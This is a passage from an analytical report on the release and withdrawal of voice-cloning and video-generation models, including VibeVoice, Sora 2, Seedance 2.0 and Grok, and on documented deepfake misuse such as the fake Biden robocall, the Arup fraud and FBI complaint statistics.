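This is roughly eight times as much as F5-TTS needed, and Microsoft trained on its own collection of podcasts. Copying the large model requires only downloading its 17.6 gigabytes of files, which takes about 25 minutes on a 100-megabit home connection.

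### The disclaimer and the watermark

Microsoft released VibeVoice with safeguards. *VibeVoice 1.5B*, the description published with the smaller model, lists three. Every recording would automatically include a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and an inaudible watermark that would let others confirm the recording came from VibeVoice. Microsoft also said it logged requests to the model in scrambled form to look for patterns of abuse, and would publish statistics every quarter.

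Microsoft could log requests only when it ran the model itself, for example in its online demo, because someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends Microsoft no requests.

It is unclear whether the disclaimer and the watermark survived in the copies. AEmotion Studio writes that all three safeguards are "baked into the released weights" and that its copy preserves them. That can't be true of the logging, since weights can't record who uses them, and AEmotion Studio reports no test of the other two. The descriptions of several other copies repeat Microsoft's. So the absence of an audible disclaimer doesn't show that a recording is genuine, or even that it didn't come from VibeVoice.

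### How Microsoft changed its explanation

In its first notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the GitHub page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". That suggested the code might return, but Microsoft had no obvious way to meet this condition. People were already running copies on their own computers, where Microsoft could not see or prevent what they did.

A copy of the page shows that the sentence was still there on December 9, even though Microsoft had started using the page to distribute a new model. Microsoft later rewrote the notice but kept the date of September 5. The notice now says only that "we have removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository", with no mention of a return. The change may have been just a routine update, since a page that offered new models was plainly no longer disabled, but it also removed the only public condition for restoring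 the code.

Microsoft also changed how it described the misuse. In the notice, it mentions "instances" of misuse. In the model's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, it has replaced the installation instructions with "Disabled due to widespread misuse".

Microsoft has not described this misuse in either place. It could have included fraud, fake statements by politicians or sexual recordings of real people. It could also have included much milder things, because the stated intent was narrow. Microsoft had released VibeVoice for research only, and its list of unintended uses included ransom demands, satire with a real person's voice and background music. "Widespread misuse" suggests something more serious than music, but outsiders can't tell how many people were harmed, if any.

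For the same reason, the case can't show whether withholding VibeVoice from the start would have prevented the harm. If people were mostly making short fake messages, they could have used F5-TTS or a commercial service instead, but if they were making long fake conversations, VibeVoice's advantage over other open models might have mattered a good deal. There is also no public evidence on whether misuse fell after September 4.

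### A narrower release in December 2025

On December 3, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, a smaller model that can produce only one speaker at a time. It starts producing speech about 0.3 seconds after it receives text and can continue for around ten minutes. It is mainly for English and has preset voices. On December 9, Microsoft added experimental voices in nine other languages, and a week later it added 11 more English voices.

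Users can't give the new model their own voice samples, because Microsoft left out the encoder VibeVoice needs to turn a sample into the numbers that describe a voice. Microsoft supplied those numbers only for the preset voices. It said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the speech start sooner. Anyone who wants another voice has to ask Microsoft's team.

In its description of the new *VibeVoice* model, Microsoft again promises a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark and forbids users to disable them, but it no longer mentions logging.

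James Betker had similarly held back one component of Tortoise, until another programmer found a workaround. The volunteers who maintain vibevoice-community added support for Microsoft's new model within a day of its release, but told users that Microsoft had removed voice cloning from it.

Microsoft's tests suggest that the missing encoder was worth holding back. With it, the new model scored 0.695 for speaker similarity on a collection of audiobooks, against 0.643 for VALL-E 2 and 0.662 for Voicebox. Microsoft had published most of a system that, on this measure, imitated people better than two models that their developers had withheld entirely. But leaving out the encoder could do little to delay voice cloning in general, because Microsoft still offered the weights of the older VibeVoice-1.5B, which can clone voices.

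Preset voices seem to be enough for many users. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed 649,000 downloads for the new model and 35,100 for VibeVoice-1.5B. These figures include automated downloads and leave out downloads of the volunteers' copies, so they are only a rough guide to what people prefer.

### What people could still download in 2026

A year after the withdrawal, the three speech models were available as follows:

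| | From Microsoft | From other people |
|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-1.5B | Weights, but not the code to run them | Weights and code |
| VibeVoice-Large | Neither | Weights and code |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | Weights and code, preset voices only | The same |

As of August 2026, the weights in Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* had not changed since the original upload. VibeVoice users had copies of Microsoft's code, whereas users of DialoGPT, Microsoft's earlier chatbot, had needed a replacement for the code that was missing.

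Microsoft did not explain why it removed only the large model's weights. One possible reason is that the large model scored much higher on speaker similarity in the podcast test.

Other people still made the large model easier to use after Microsoft removed the weights. In June 2026 the programmer gafiatulin offered *VibeVoice CoreAI*, a version converted for Apple computers. AEmotion Studio's program MAESTRO downloads the model for the user and shrinks it to fit on cheaper graphics cards. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts it to one of the most widely used software libraries for AI models. That version was online in late August 2026, with voice cloning intact, on the site from which Microsoft had removed the original.

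The license makes it hard for Microsoft to object to copies of VibeVoice. Microsoft released the model under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files as long as they include the license itself. The license has no provision for withdrawing this permission, and both AEmotion Studio and vibevoice-community rely on that permission. Microsoft's description of the model did add that it was "not intended or licensed" for impersonating someone without recorded consent. That restriction might help Microsoft against an impersonator, though it is hard to reconcile with such a permissive license. It gives Microsoft little basis for acting against someone who merely hosts a copy.

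### Why Microsoft could not recall it

Microsoft could delete its own copy of the large model, but not anyone else's. A stricter license would have given Microsoft a better legal claim against websites that host the model, but it would not have removed the files from fraudsters' computers, and fraudsters have no reason to obey a license.

Microsoft could still shut down what it hosted, and the project's page now marks the option to try VibeVoice-1.5B online as "Disabled". But this control is weaker once the weights are public, because others can host the same model.

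The withdrawal may still have put off some casual users, because people who heard about VibeVoice later had to find a copy and decide whether to trust it. Microsoft also stopped distributing its best version of a tool that it knew people were misusing. But the withdrawal delayed anyone determined to use the large model by about a day at most.

A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall weights it has published. This matters most when the developer is unsure how people will use the model. Within ten days of releasing VibeVoice, Microsoft found misuse that it considered serious enough to justify a withdrawal. If Microsoft had offered VibeVoice only as a hosted service during those ten days, it might have seen some of the same misuse and could then have shut the service down without leaving copies of the weights in circulation.

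## Real people in video and image generators, 2025 and 2026

General video generators can put a real person into almost any scene a user describes, with matching sound. The best-known ones run on their makers' servers, so the makers can decide whether users may depict real people. OpenAI set limits before it launched Sora 2. ByteDance set them a day after Seedance 2.0 went viral, and xAI did so only after people had used Grok to make sexualized images on an enormous scale. Anyone could still download open-weight models that had no such limits.

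### Consent in Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an invitation-only app for sharing the videos. Users who wanted to appear in videos filmed themselves from several angles and recorded themselves speaking. OpenAI first called the resulting likeness a cameo and later a character.

According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), people chose who could use their character and could withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that included it, including other users' unpublished drafts. This gave them more control than the one-time consent check for OpenAI's Custom Voices.

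OpenAI tried to stop Sora 2 from depicting real people who had not opted in. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company restricted uploads of videos and of realistic photographs of people, and did not let users generate public figures from a text description. It also tested its filters with thousands of prompts written to get around them. The filters stopped 98.4 percent of the sexual videos that used somebody's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4 percent of the acceptable videos in that category.

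OpenAI did not publish how often Sora recognized real people who had not agreed to the use of their likeness, and Sora soon failed to do this reliably. Users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA. The union said OpenAI had apologized, and in October the company promised stronger protection, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

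The written rule against depicting real people made no exception for the dead, but users could generate likenesses of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* describes fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and making racist remarks. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him.

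OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in mid-October 2025, after his estate complained. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that other estates could also ask it to stop, according to CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025). The company was thus supposed to block videos of living people unless they opted in, but it allowed videos of dead people until someone with legal authority objected.

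OpenAI later loosened the rule on photographs. By March 23, 2026, users could upload pictures of family and friends and turn them into videos if they declared that everyone shown had agreed (OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those with characters. But the declaration is a weak check on consent, since someone who wants to humiliate a classmate will probably lie about having permission.

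The next day OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. The app and website shut down on April 26, and developer access was set to end on September 24 (OpenAI help page, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). OpenAI also dropped its plans to add video generation to ChatGPT (Field, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026). Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI closed Sora to protect people's likenesses.

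No public data show what people did after Sora turned them away or after they lost access when the app closed. Some may have given up, and others may have gone to another generator.

### ByteDance's OmniHuman-1 and Seedance 2.0

In February 2025 ByteDance researchers described OmniHuman-1, a talking-face model that can also make people sing and, unlike VASA-1, move their hands and bodies. Teams that train such models usually discard clips in which the lips don't match the sound closely enough. The OmniHuman team kept many of these clips and used text or body poses to guide the model instead, so it could still learn from them how people move. This let the team train on about 18,700 hours of video, compared with about 109 for Hallo.

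ByteDance published the OmniHuman paper and some striking samples, but said on the project's page that it offered no service or download. It gave no reason there, so it may have been cautious or may not have finished the product. In May 2025 another Chinese company, Tencent, released the weights of HunyuanVideo-Avatar, which also animates a photographed person from sound. The replication lag to usable weights was therefore less than four months, though the two models may not be equal in quality. ByteDance later sold access to OmniHuman as a hosted service.

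ByteDance let people try Seedance 2.0, its next major video generator, before restricting it. In early February 2026, the Chinese video channel MediaStorm showed that Seedance could produce a person's voice from a photograph of their face, without a voice sample. The model had presumably learned the voice from videos of that person, since a face alone doesn't reveal how someone sounds.

On February 9 the operators of Jimeng, ByteDance's video app in China, stopped accepting realistic pictures or videos of people as references. Jimeng and Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, also began asking users to record their own face and voice as a live check, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). The ban came one day after Seedance 2.0 went viral, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance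 2.0* (2026). The model officially launched on February 12, so ByteDance restricted it before most people could use it.

A ban on uploaded photographs protects private people better than it protects celebrities, because a model may already have learned a famous face in training. Within days, ByteDance promised further safeguards against celebrity deepfakes, after Disney and Paramount sent it legal letters about their characters (Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026)).

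ByteDance then put off the worldwide launch planned for mid-March while its engineers worked on safeguards, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). The dispute was mainly about copyright, so the delay is little evidence of whether ByteDance was concerned about people's likenesses. ByteDance later sold the model through its video editor CapCut, its cloud services and outside companies, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

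There is no public data on what users did after ByteDance rejected their photographs. They could have used Wan instead, a family of open-weight video models from Alibaba that can turn a single photograph into a short clip.

### Grok and the edited photographs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was much more permissive. It deliberately let its generator, Grok Imagine, produce sexual videos, which Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe as fairly unusual for a leading hosted model. Grok also has an account on X, Musk's social network, and users could ask it to edit a photograph that someone else had posted. In late December 2025 large numbers of people began using it to undress women or put them in revealing clothes. The results often appeared publicly, under the victim's own post.

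Two estimates of the scale are in circulation. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, cite one of 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found 7,751 such images in one hour on January 8, 2026, and they describe this as the peak. The estimates don't fit together, because 3 million images in 11 days would be

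3,000,000 ÷ (11 × 24) ≈ 11,400 images an hour

on average, which is well above the supposed peak. The researchers probably covered different sets of images or defined "sexualized" differently. Neither number tells us how many real people the images showed. But even the lower one means thousands of images an hour.

xAI responded in steps. On January 9 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to trace but left the function in place. On January 14 X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, including for subscribers. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation into X. The European Commission opened another on January 26. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report that Ding,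 Suresh and Venkatasubramanian cite in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

Grok is the best evidence in these cases that a hosted tool can increase misuse even when free substitutes exist. People had been able to download models for making such images since 2022, yet Grok's estimated 3 million images work out to about 270,000 a day. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 images and videos in 41 days, about 590 a day, on a 4chan board where people request sexual fakes. The comparison is rough because the board is only one of many places where people share fakes, and the researchers counted only explicit material there. But the gap is so large that Grok probably attracted many people who would never have installed a model. A developer who leaves such a function out of a popular app may therefore prevent a lot of casual abuse.

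It is much less clear where Grok's users went after the restrictions. Cui and colleagues collected their 4chan data from January 27 to March 8, just afterward. They attributed over 42 percent of the images to the open-weight Stable Diffusion family and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan. But they have no comparable figures for December, so they can't show whether former Grok users had joined the board.

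### Downloadable models of particular people

OpenAI had tried to limit images of real people earlier, with its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It kept the model's weights private, filtered sexual images out of the training data and blocked celebrities' names. Four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could also make photorealistic images. Stable Diffusion included a filter for sexual content, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off.

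Stable Diffusion did not know what most private people looked like, so users taught it. A common technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on. Suppose that W is one of the model's tables of weights. LoRA replaces it with

W + B · A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain only 2 × 3,000 × 16 = 96,000 numbers, about 1 percent as many. An add-on for one person is therefore cheap to make and easy to share, but it is useless without the original model's weights.

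*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for customized image generators. The tag almost always meant that a model depicted a particular real person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four fifths were LoRA add-ons. One user had uploaded 975 models, but almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one. The people depicted under this tag included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

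The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and a newer open-weight family, Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They read each variant's name and description to judge whether it was made to depict a particular person. About 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 percent of the Flux variants were. Of these roughly 2,080 variants, 96 percent depicted women.

Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so uploaders could post a model with an innocent sample picture and users could make suggestive ones themselves. According to some model descriptions, 20 photographs were enough to train an add-on, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

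These figures measure the supply of tools better than the harm done with them. Many downloads may have led to harmless pictures or none at all, while one person could use a single download to make thousands of abusive images. Hawkins and colleagues could not count models that people kept or shared privately. They also generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test how convincing the models were.

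New "Celebrity" models on Civitai became noticeably more common in August 2024, when Flux came out. This suggests that better open weights can add to misuse even when older ones are already good enough for some people. However, Civitai was growing anyway, which may explain some of the increase.

### Where users went when a source closed

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Kamachee and colleagues report that users organized to save more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite removal requests. The saved models amounted to about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban may therefore have made many of the rest harder to find, but nobody has measured how many survived elsewhere or whether the saved ones were the most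 popular.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in the sharing of such resources on 4chan that July and August, and calls it "possible displacement". The two-month delay makes the connection uncertain.

MrDeepfakes, a large website for sexual fakes of celebrities, also closed that May, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites. For each site, they combined activity in its other pornographic sections into a comparison that closely matched activity in the fakes section before May. Afterward, posts and requests for fakes rose above the comparison on all three sites and stayed there for a prolonged period.

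Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved and did not shrink overall. Their results don't suggest that people were deterred, but they can't quite establish that the total didn't fall, because the rise on three sites could be smaller than what disappeared with MrDeepfakes. On one of those sites the rise began before the bill passed, and Civitai's ban in the same month makes it hard to separate the causes.

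Kamachee and colleagues argue that limits can still help after one unrestricted model is public. Many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles may put them off. The researchers cite work on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is imperfect because a frustrated pirate can buy the film, whereas someone who wants a fake of a classmate has no legitimate alternative. But the piracy research shows that people often don't bother to look for something that is still available.

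Their most direct evidence comes from Stability AI, which filtered adult images out of the training data for one generation of Stable Diffusion. They counted the variants on Civitai with a tag for adult content, and the search results for three related words:

| | First released | Adult variants | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | Over 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | November 2022 | 186 | 128 |
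| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 19,015 | Over 300,000 |

The filtering probably made version 2 much less useful for sexual fakes, although some people also disliked it for other reasons. Its effect on the total supply of fakes was smaller, because people could keep using version 1. They had no better model for the purpose until Stability AI released XL eight months later. Kamachee and colleagues believe the company had gone back to training on adult images after users complained.

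## Which tools were used in documented misuse

In most reported frauds with fake voices or faces, the public does not know which program the culprits used. The two best-documented voice cases both involve ElevenLabs, a start-up that opened voice cloning to anyone in January 2023. Microsoft described VALL-E that same month but withheld it. There is good evidence that people make fake sexual images with open-weight models, but much less that fraudsters clone voices with them.

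### ElevenLabs opens voice cloning to everyone

ElevenLabs launched a test version of its service on January 23, 2023, mainly for people who wanted to narrate books, newsletters and videos. In its announcement, ElevenLabs (2023) said its model could clone a voice from as little as five seconds of speech, though the public tool called for about a minute. Sign-up was quick, and cloning was free.

Six days later, users of the forum 4chan posted fake celebrity recordings, including one of the actor Emma Watson's voice reading from *Mein Kampf* and another of the commentator Ben Shapiro's voice making racist remarks about a congresswoman. Vice found that a post with many of the clips also linked to ElevenLabs' service. Some 4chan users said the company had banned them, according to SpaceDaily's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). The AI Incident Database's *Incident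 508* calls ElevenLabs' role "alleged", but the company soon said that free, anonymous accounts had produced the malicious content.

ElevenLabs responded within days by restricting cloning to paying customers, while free users kept the preset voices. It also began banning offenders and said it could trace any clip to the account that made it. The company admitted that charging money "won't always prevent abuse" but expected it to make users less anonymous, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*. It considered checking every cloning request by hand, or making users read a set text aloud, as Lyrebird had done in 2017.

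The company also promised a public detector for the following week but did not launch it until June, by which time ElevenLabs (2023) counted more than a million users. In the launch post, ElevenLabs reported that the detector was over 99 percent accurate on unmodified clips and over 90 percent accurate on clips with certain common alterations. The detector does not cover other companies' voices or open models.

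Hosting the model let ElevenLabs change the rules for every user at once, which Microsoft could not do after it released VibeVoice. But ElevenLabs could not recall the clips already in circulation, and it published no figures on whether abuse fell.

The episode also gives some idea of what a free cloning service from Microsoft or OpenAI might have led to. Tortoise had been available to download for nine months by then, but this wave of abuse came in the first week of ElevenLabs' free website. ElevenLabs' voices were probably better than Tortoise's, and the site was certainly easier to use, so it's hard to say whether quality or ease of use attracted people more.

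### The fake Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey", one of Biden's favorite expressions, and told Democrats to save their votes for November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, he emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 the previous morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The acquaintance, a New Orleans magician named Paul Carpenter, told NBC News, in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the recording took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 on Kramer's behalf.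 A calling company then placed 9,581 calls, which appeared to come from the phone of a local Democratic organizer.

The evidence that Carpenter used ElevenLabs is unusually strong. Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, compared the recording with the output of 122 speech systems and reported a 99 percent likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using similar components." Carpenter later showed NBC how he had made the recording with ElevenLabs, and he had what appeared to be a complete, clearer version of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him*. The FCC's order also names ElevenLabs, but it relies on Pindrop and NBC, so it isn't independent evidence.

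Without Carpenter, the identification would have been much weaker. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* that when Bloomberg ran the attorney general's copy of the call through ElevenLabs' own detector, it gave a 2 percent likelihood that the recording was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. After Pindrop removed the silences and background noise, the same detector gave 84 percent. A phone line strips out many of the details that detectors rely on, and an ordinary victim of phone fraud usually has no recording.

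By then ElevenLabs required a payment card for cloning, but Carpenter still made the recording, which cost $1. The card requirement may have made him easier to find. ElevenLabs traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account within a week of the calls, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Murphy and colleagues. The FCC, however, reached Kramer by tracing the calls back from one phone company to the next. A consent check that required the speaker to read a sentence might have prevented this fake, since Biden would not have read one for Carpenter. At the time, ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians if listeners could tell that the clip was a parody. It now blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices, much like the no-go list that OpenAI proposed.

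The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call, for falsifying the caller ID, so he could have faced a similar fine if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. He told the Associated Press that he had spent about $500 to warn the country about AI (Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*). In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, and he said he would not pay the FCC fine (Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

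OpenAI was still withholding Voice Engine's cloning function when Carpenter made the recording, but this made no difference to him because he could get an adequate voice from ElevenLabs for a dollar. If ElevenLabs had also withheld cloning, he could have tried XTTS-v2 or OpenVoice, which were already free to download, though he might not have finished in 20 minutes. An impressionist could perhaps have recorded the message too.

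### Frauds in which the tool is unknown

The earliest well-known fraud using an allegedly cloned voice happened in March 2019. The head of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was his boss at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a Hungarian account. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), he recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. By the time the caller rang a third time that day to ask for another payment, the executive had become suspicious, partly because the call came from an Austrian number.

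Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, believed the criminals had used commercial software, reportedly because he had tried one such product on his own voice and found the result realistic. This makes the theory plausible, but a skilled human mimic could also have made the calls. The police closed their investigation, and Kirsch said investigators had not identified any suspects. The criminals could not have used Corentin Jemine's open version of Google's voice cloner, which came out two months after the calls.

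In January 2024, fraudsters tricked an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong into making 15 transfers worth $25.6 million in total, according to Fortune (2024). He had received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, and then joined a video call with several apparent colleagues. Arup confirmed that the voices and images were fake. Police believed that the fraudsters had worked from public videos of the people they impersonated. The police have not named the program used.

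The fake colleagues never talked with the employee. The fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance, a police officer told Hong Kong Free Press (2024). They gave their instructions, found an excuse to end the meeting and continued by text message, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*. They therefore did not need a model that could animate a face in real time, and could discard any video that looked wrong. Three months later, Microsoft announced VASA-1, whose main advantage was real-time speed. Face-swapping software and slower tools such as SadTalker were already public, but nothing links the Arup fraud to either.

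The same reply describes two other frauds. A gang allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000 between September 2022 and July 2023. Police arrested nine people, but the reply does not name the program. In May 2024, an employee of another company sent nearly HK$4 million after a video meeting of almost 30 minutes with a fake boss. Here too, police believed the criminals had altered public videos and played them during the call.

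In May 2025 the FBI warned that unknown people had been posing as senior US officials since April. They sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages to other officials and their contacts, partly to get into their personal accounts. In December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (FBI, 2025) moved the start of the activity back to 2023. CyberScoop reported that the people responsible were still unknown. The software they used is not publicly known either.

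The FBI's first notice put the start of this campaign more than a year too late, so reported start dates may be unreliable for comparing misuse with model releases. The activity since 2023 may also have begun with text messages, in which case the cloned voices came later.

### A fake Harris clip traced to Tortoise

The clearest reported link between a prominent fake voice and an open model comes from a video Elon Musk reposted on X in July 2024, in which Vice President Kamala Harris seemed to ridicule herself. The video's creator had labeled it a parody and later acknowledged using AI for the voice. Musk's post had 133 million views within five days.

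*VP Harris Deepfake Raises Election Integrity Questions* (Gupta, 2024) reports that Pindrop divided the deepfake's soundtrack into four-second pieces and judged 15 of them synthetic and six genuine. The company compared the synthetic voice with more than 350 systems and identified Tortoise, James Betker's voice model, as the source.

That doesn't necessarily mean the creator downloaded Tortoise. Pindrop found three websites offering imitations of Harris's voice, and one of them, 101soundboard, seemed to run on Tortoise. XTTS-v2 is also based on Tortoise, so its voices might carry similar traces. Carpenter's account supported Pindrop's analysis in the Biden case, but no comparable confession supports its analysis here.

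If Pindrop is right, Betker's model was good enough for a widely seen political clip more than two years after its release, even though open models had improved a great deal by then. The video was presented as a parody, so it doesn't show that people believed the imitation.

### What the statistics count

The most recent large set of figures comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects the public's reports of online crime. In its report for 2025, published in April 2026, the center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses, based on totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

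The table compares AI-linked losses with the FBI's totals for three types of fraud. The AI-linked amounts come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment.

| | All reported losses | AI-linked losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
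| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-linked losses. Calls that use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in trouble, a common example of the dangers of voice cloning, account for a little over $5 million, or less than 1 percent. Such calls can still be terrifying, and many victims may never report them. One fraud as large as Arup's would nearly double the figure for business email compromise.

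Older people lost $352 million, or 39 percent, of the AI-linked total, according to AARP, an American organization for older people. People over 60 reported a similar share, 37 percent, of all internet-crime losses. If AI made fraud especially effective against older people, one might expect a bigger difference, although a bigger difference could go unreported if victims did not recognize that AI was used.

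These figures can't show how much harm voice and face models cause. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) explains that the FBI's category also includes false documents and invented social media profiles. The count covers complaints that refer to AI, according to PPC Land, and victims often can't tell whether criminals used it. The FBI said the true total could be higher, and SecureWorld calls $893 million "a floor". But the total could also be too high, because some victims may blame AI for a human voice, or for a fake video that had little to do with their decision to pay. For example, a parent who hears a stranger sobbing on a bad line may remember it as their daughter's voice and assume it was cloned.

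The FBI has no earlier figures of this kind, so nobody can use its data to check whether fraud rose after F5-TTS or any other model came out.

An older study of press reports shows more clearly which kinds of tools people used. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and found that most involved easily accessible tools that required little technical skill. Three of the six researchers worked at Google DeepMind. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, which they recorded 56 times, 28 with audio and 21 with video. Fraud was the aim in 22 instances and influencing public opinion in 20.

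The finding about skill fits the Biden robocall well, but it does not show whether people mostly used commercial or open tools. Marchal and colleagues counted tactics, aims and types of media. Their search keywords included image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion but no voice-cloning product. However, they also searched for "deepfake" and used a broader monitoring tool. They acknowledge that journalists favor sensational stories and that covert misuse may go unreported. Their study begins in the month ElevenLabs opened, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

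Companies that sell speech software have reason to describe misuse as rare, while those that sell detection software have reason to describe it as common. In January 2024 ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that 99 percent of the uses the company saw were positive. The service had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If the remaining 1 percent of uses had produced 1 percent of the audio, that would have been more than a year of recordings. The company then had 40 employees, five of whom moderated content.

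A Hong Kong legislator cited a study that had reportedly found ten times as many deepfake scams in the first quarter of 2024 as a year earlier. The government replied that police had received only three fraud cases involving deepfakes since they began counting them in 2023, one of them from that quarter. Both counts could be accurate if the study included failed attempts, such as fake faces that a bank's identity check rejected. Neither is a reliable total for successful fraud.

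### Did misusers wait, pay or download?

The people responsible for this misuse may have waited until tools as good as the withheld models became available, used commercial products in the meantime, or used open models. Different people may have done different things.

| Case | Date | Tool | Main evidence for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm | March 2019 | Unknown, possibly commercial | An insurer's opinion |
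| Celebrity clips on 4chan | January 2023 | ElevenLabs | Links in posts and the company's response |
| Arup | January 2024 | Unknown | None |
| Biden robocall | January 2024 | ElevenLabs | The maker's account and audio analysis |
| Harris video | July 2024 | Tortoise, possibly through a website | One company's audio analysis |
| Impersonated US officials | 2023 to 2025 | Unknown | None |

The people in the first five cases acted before the public had a model as good as the withheld ones. Their misuse came before the October 2024 release of F5-TTS, an open-weight model about as good as Voicebox, and well before OpenAI sold Custom Voices. The campaign against US officials continued after F5-TTS came out, but at least some form of it had begun earlier.

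These cases provide little evidence about people who did wait, because someone who tried Tortoise in 2022, found it too crude and gave up would not appear in any list of incidents. The security company Recorded Future (2023) found that some criminals interested in voice cloning doubted they could use the available services as they then were. It thought those without expert English might hesitate most. This is some evidence of delay, though better voices might not have solved their problem.

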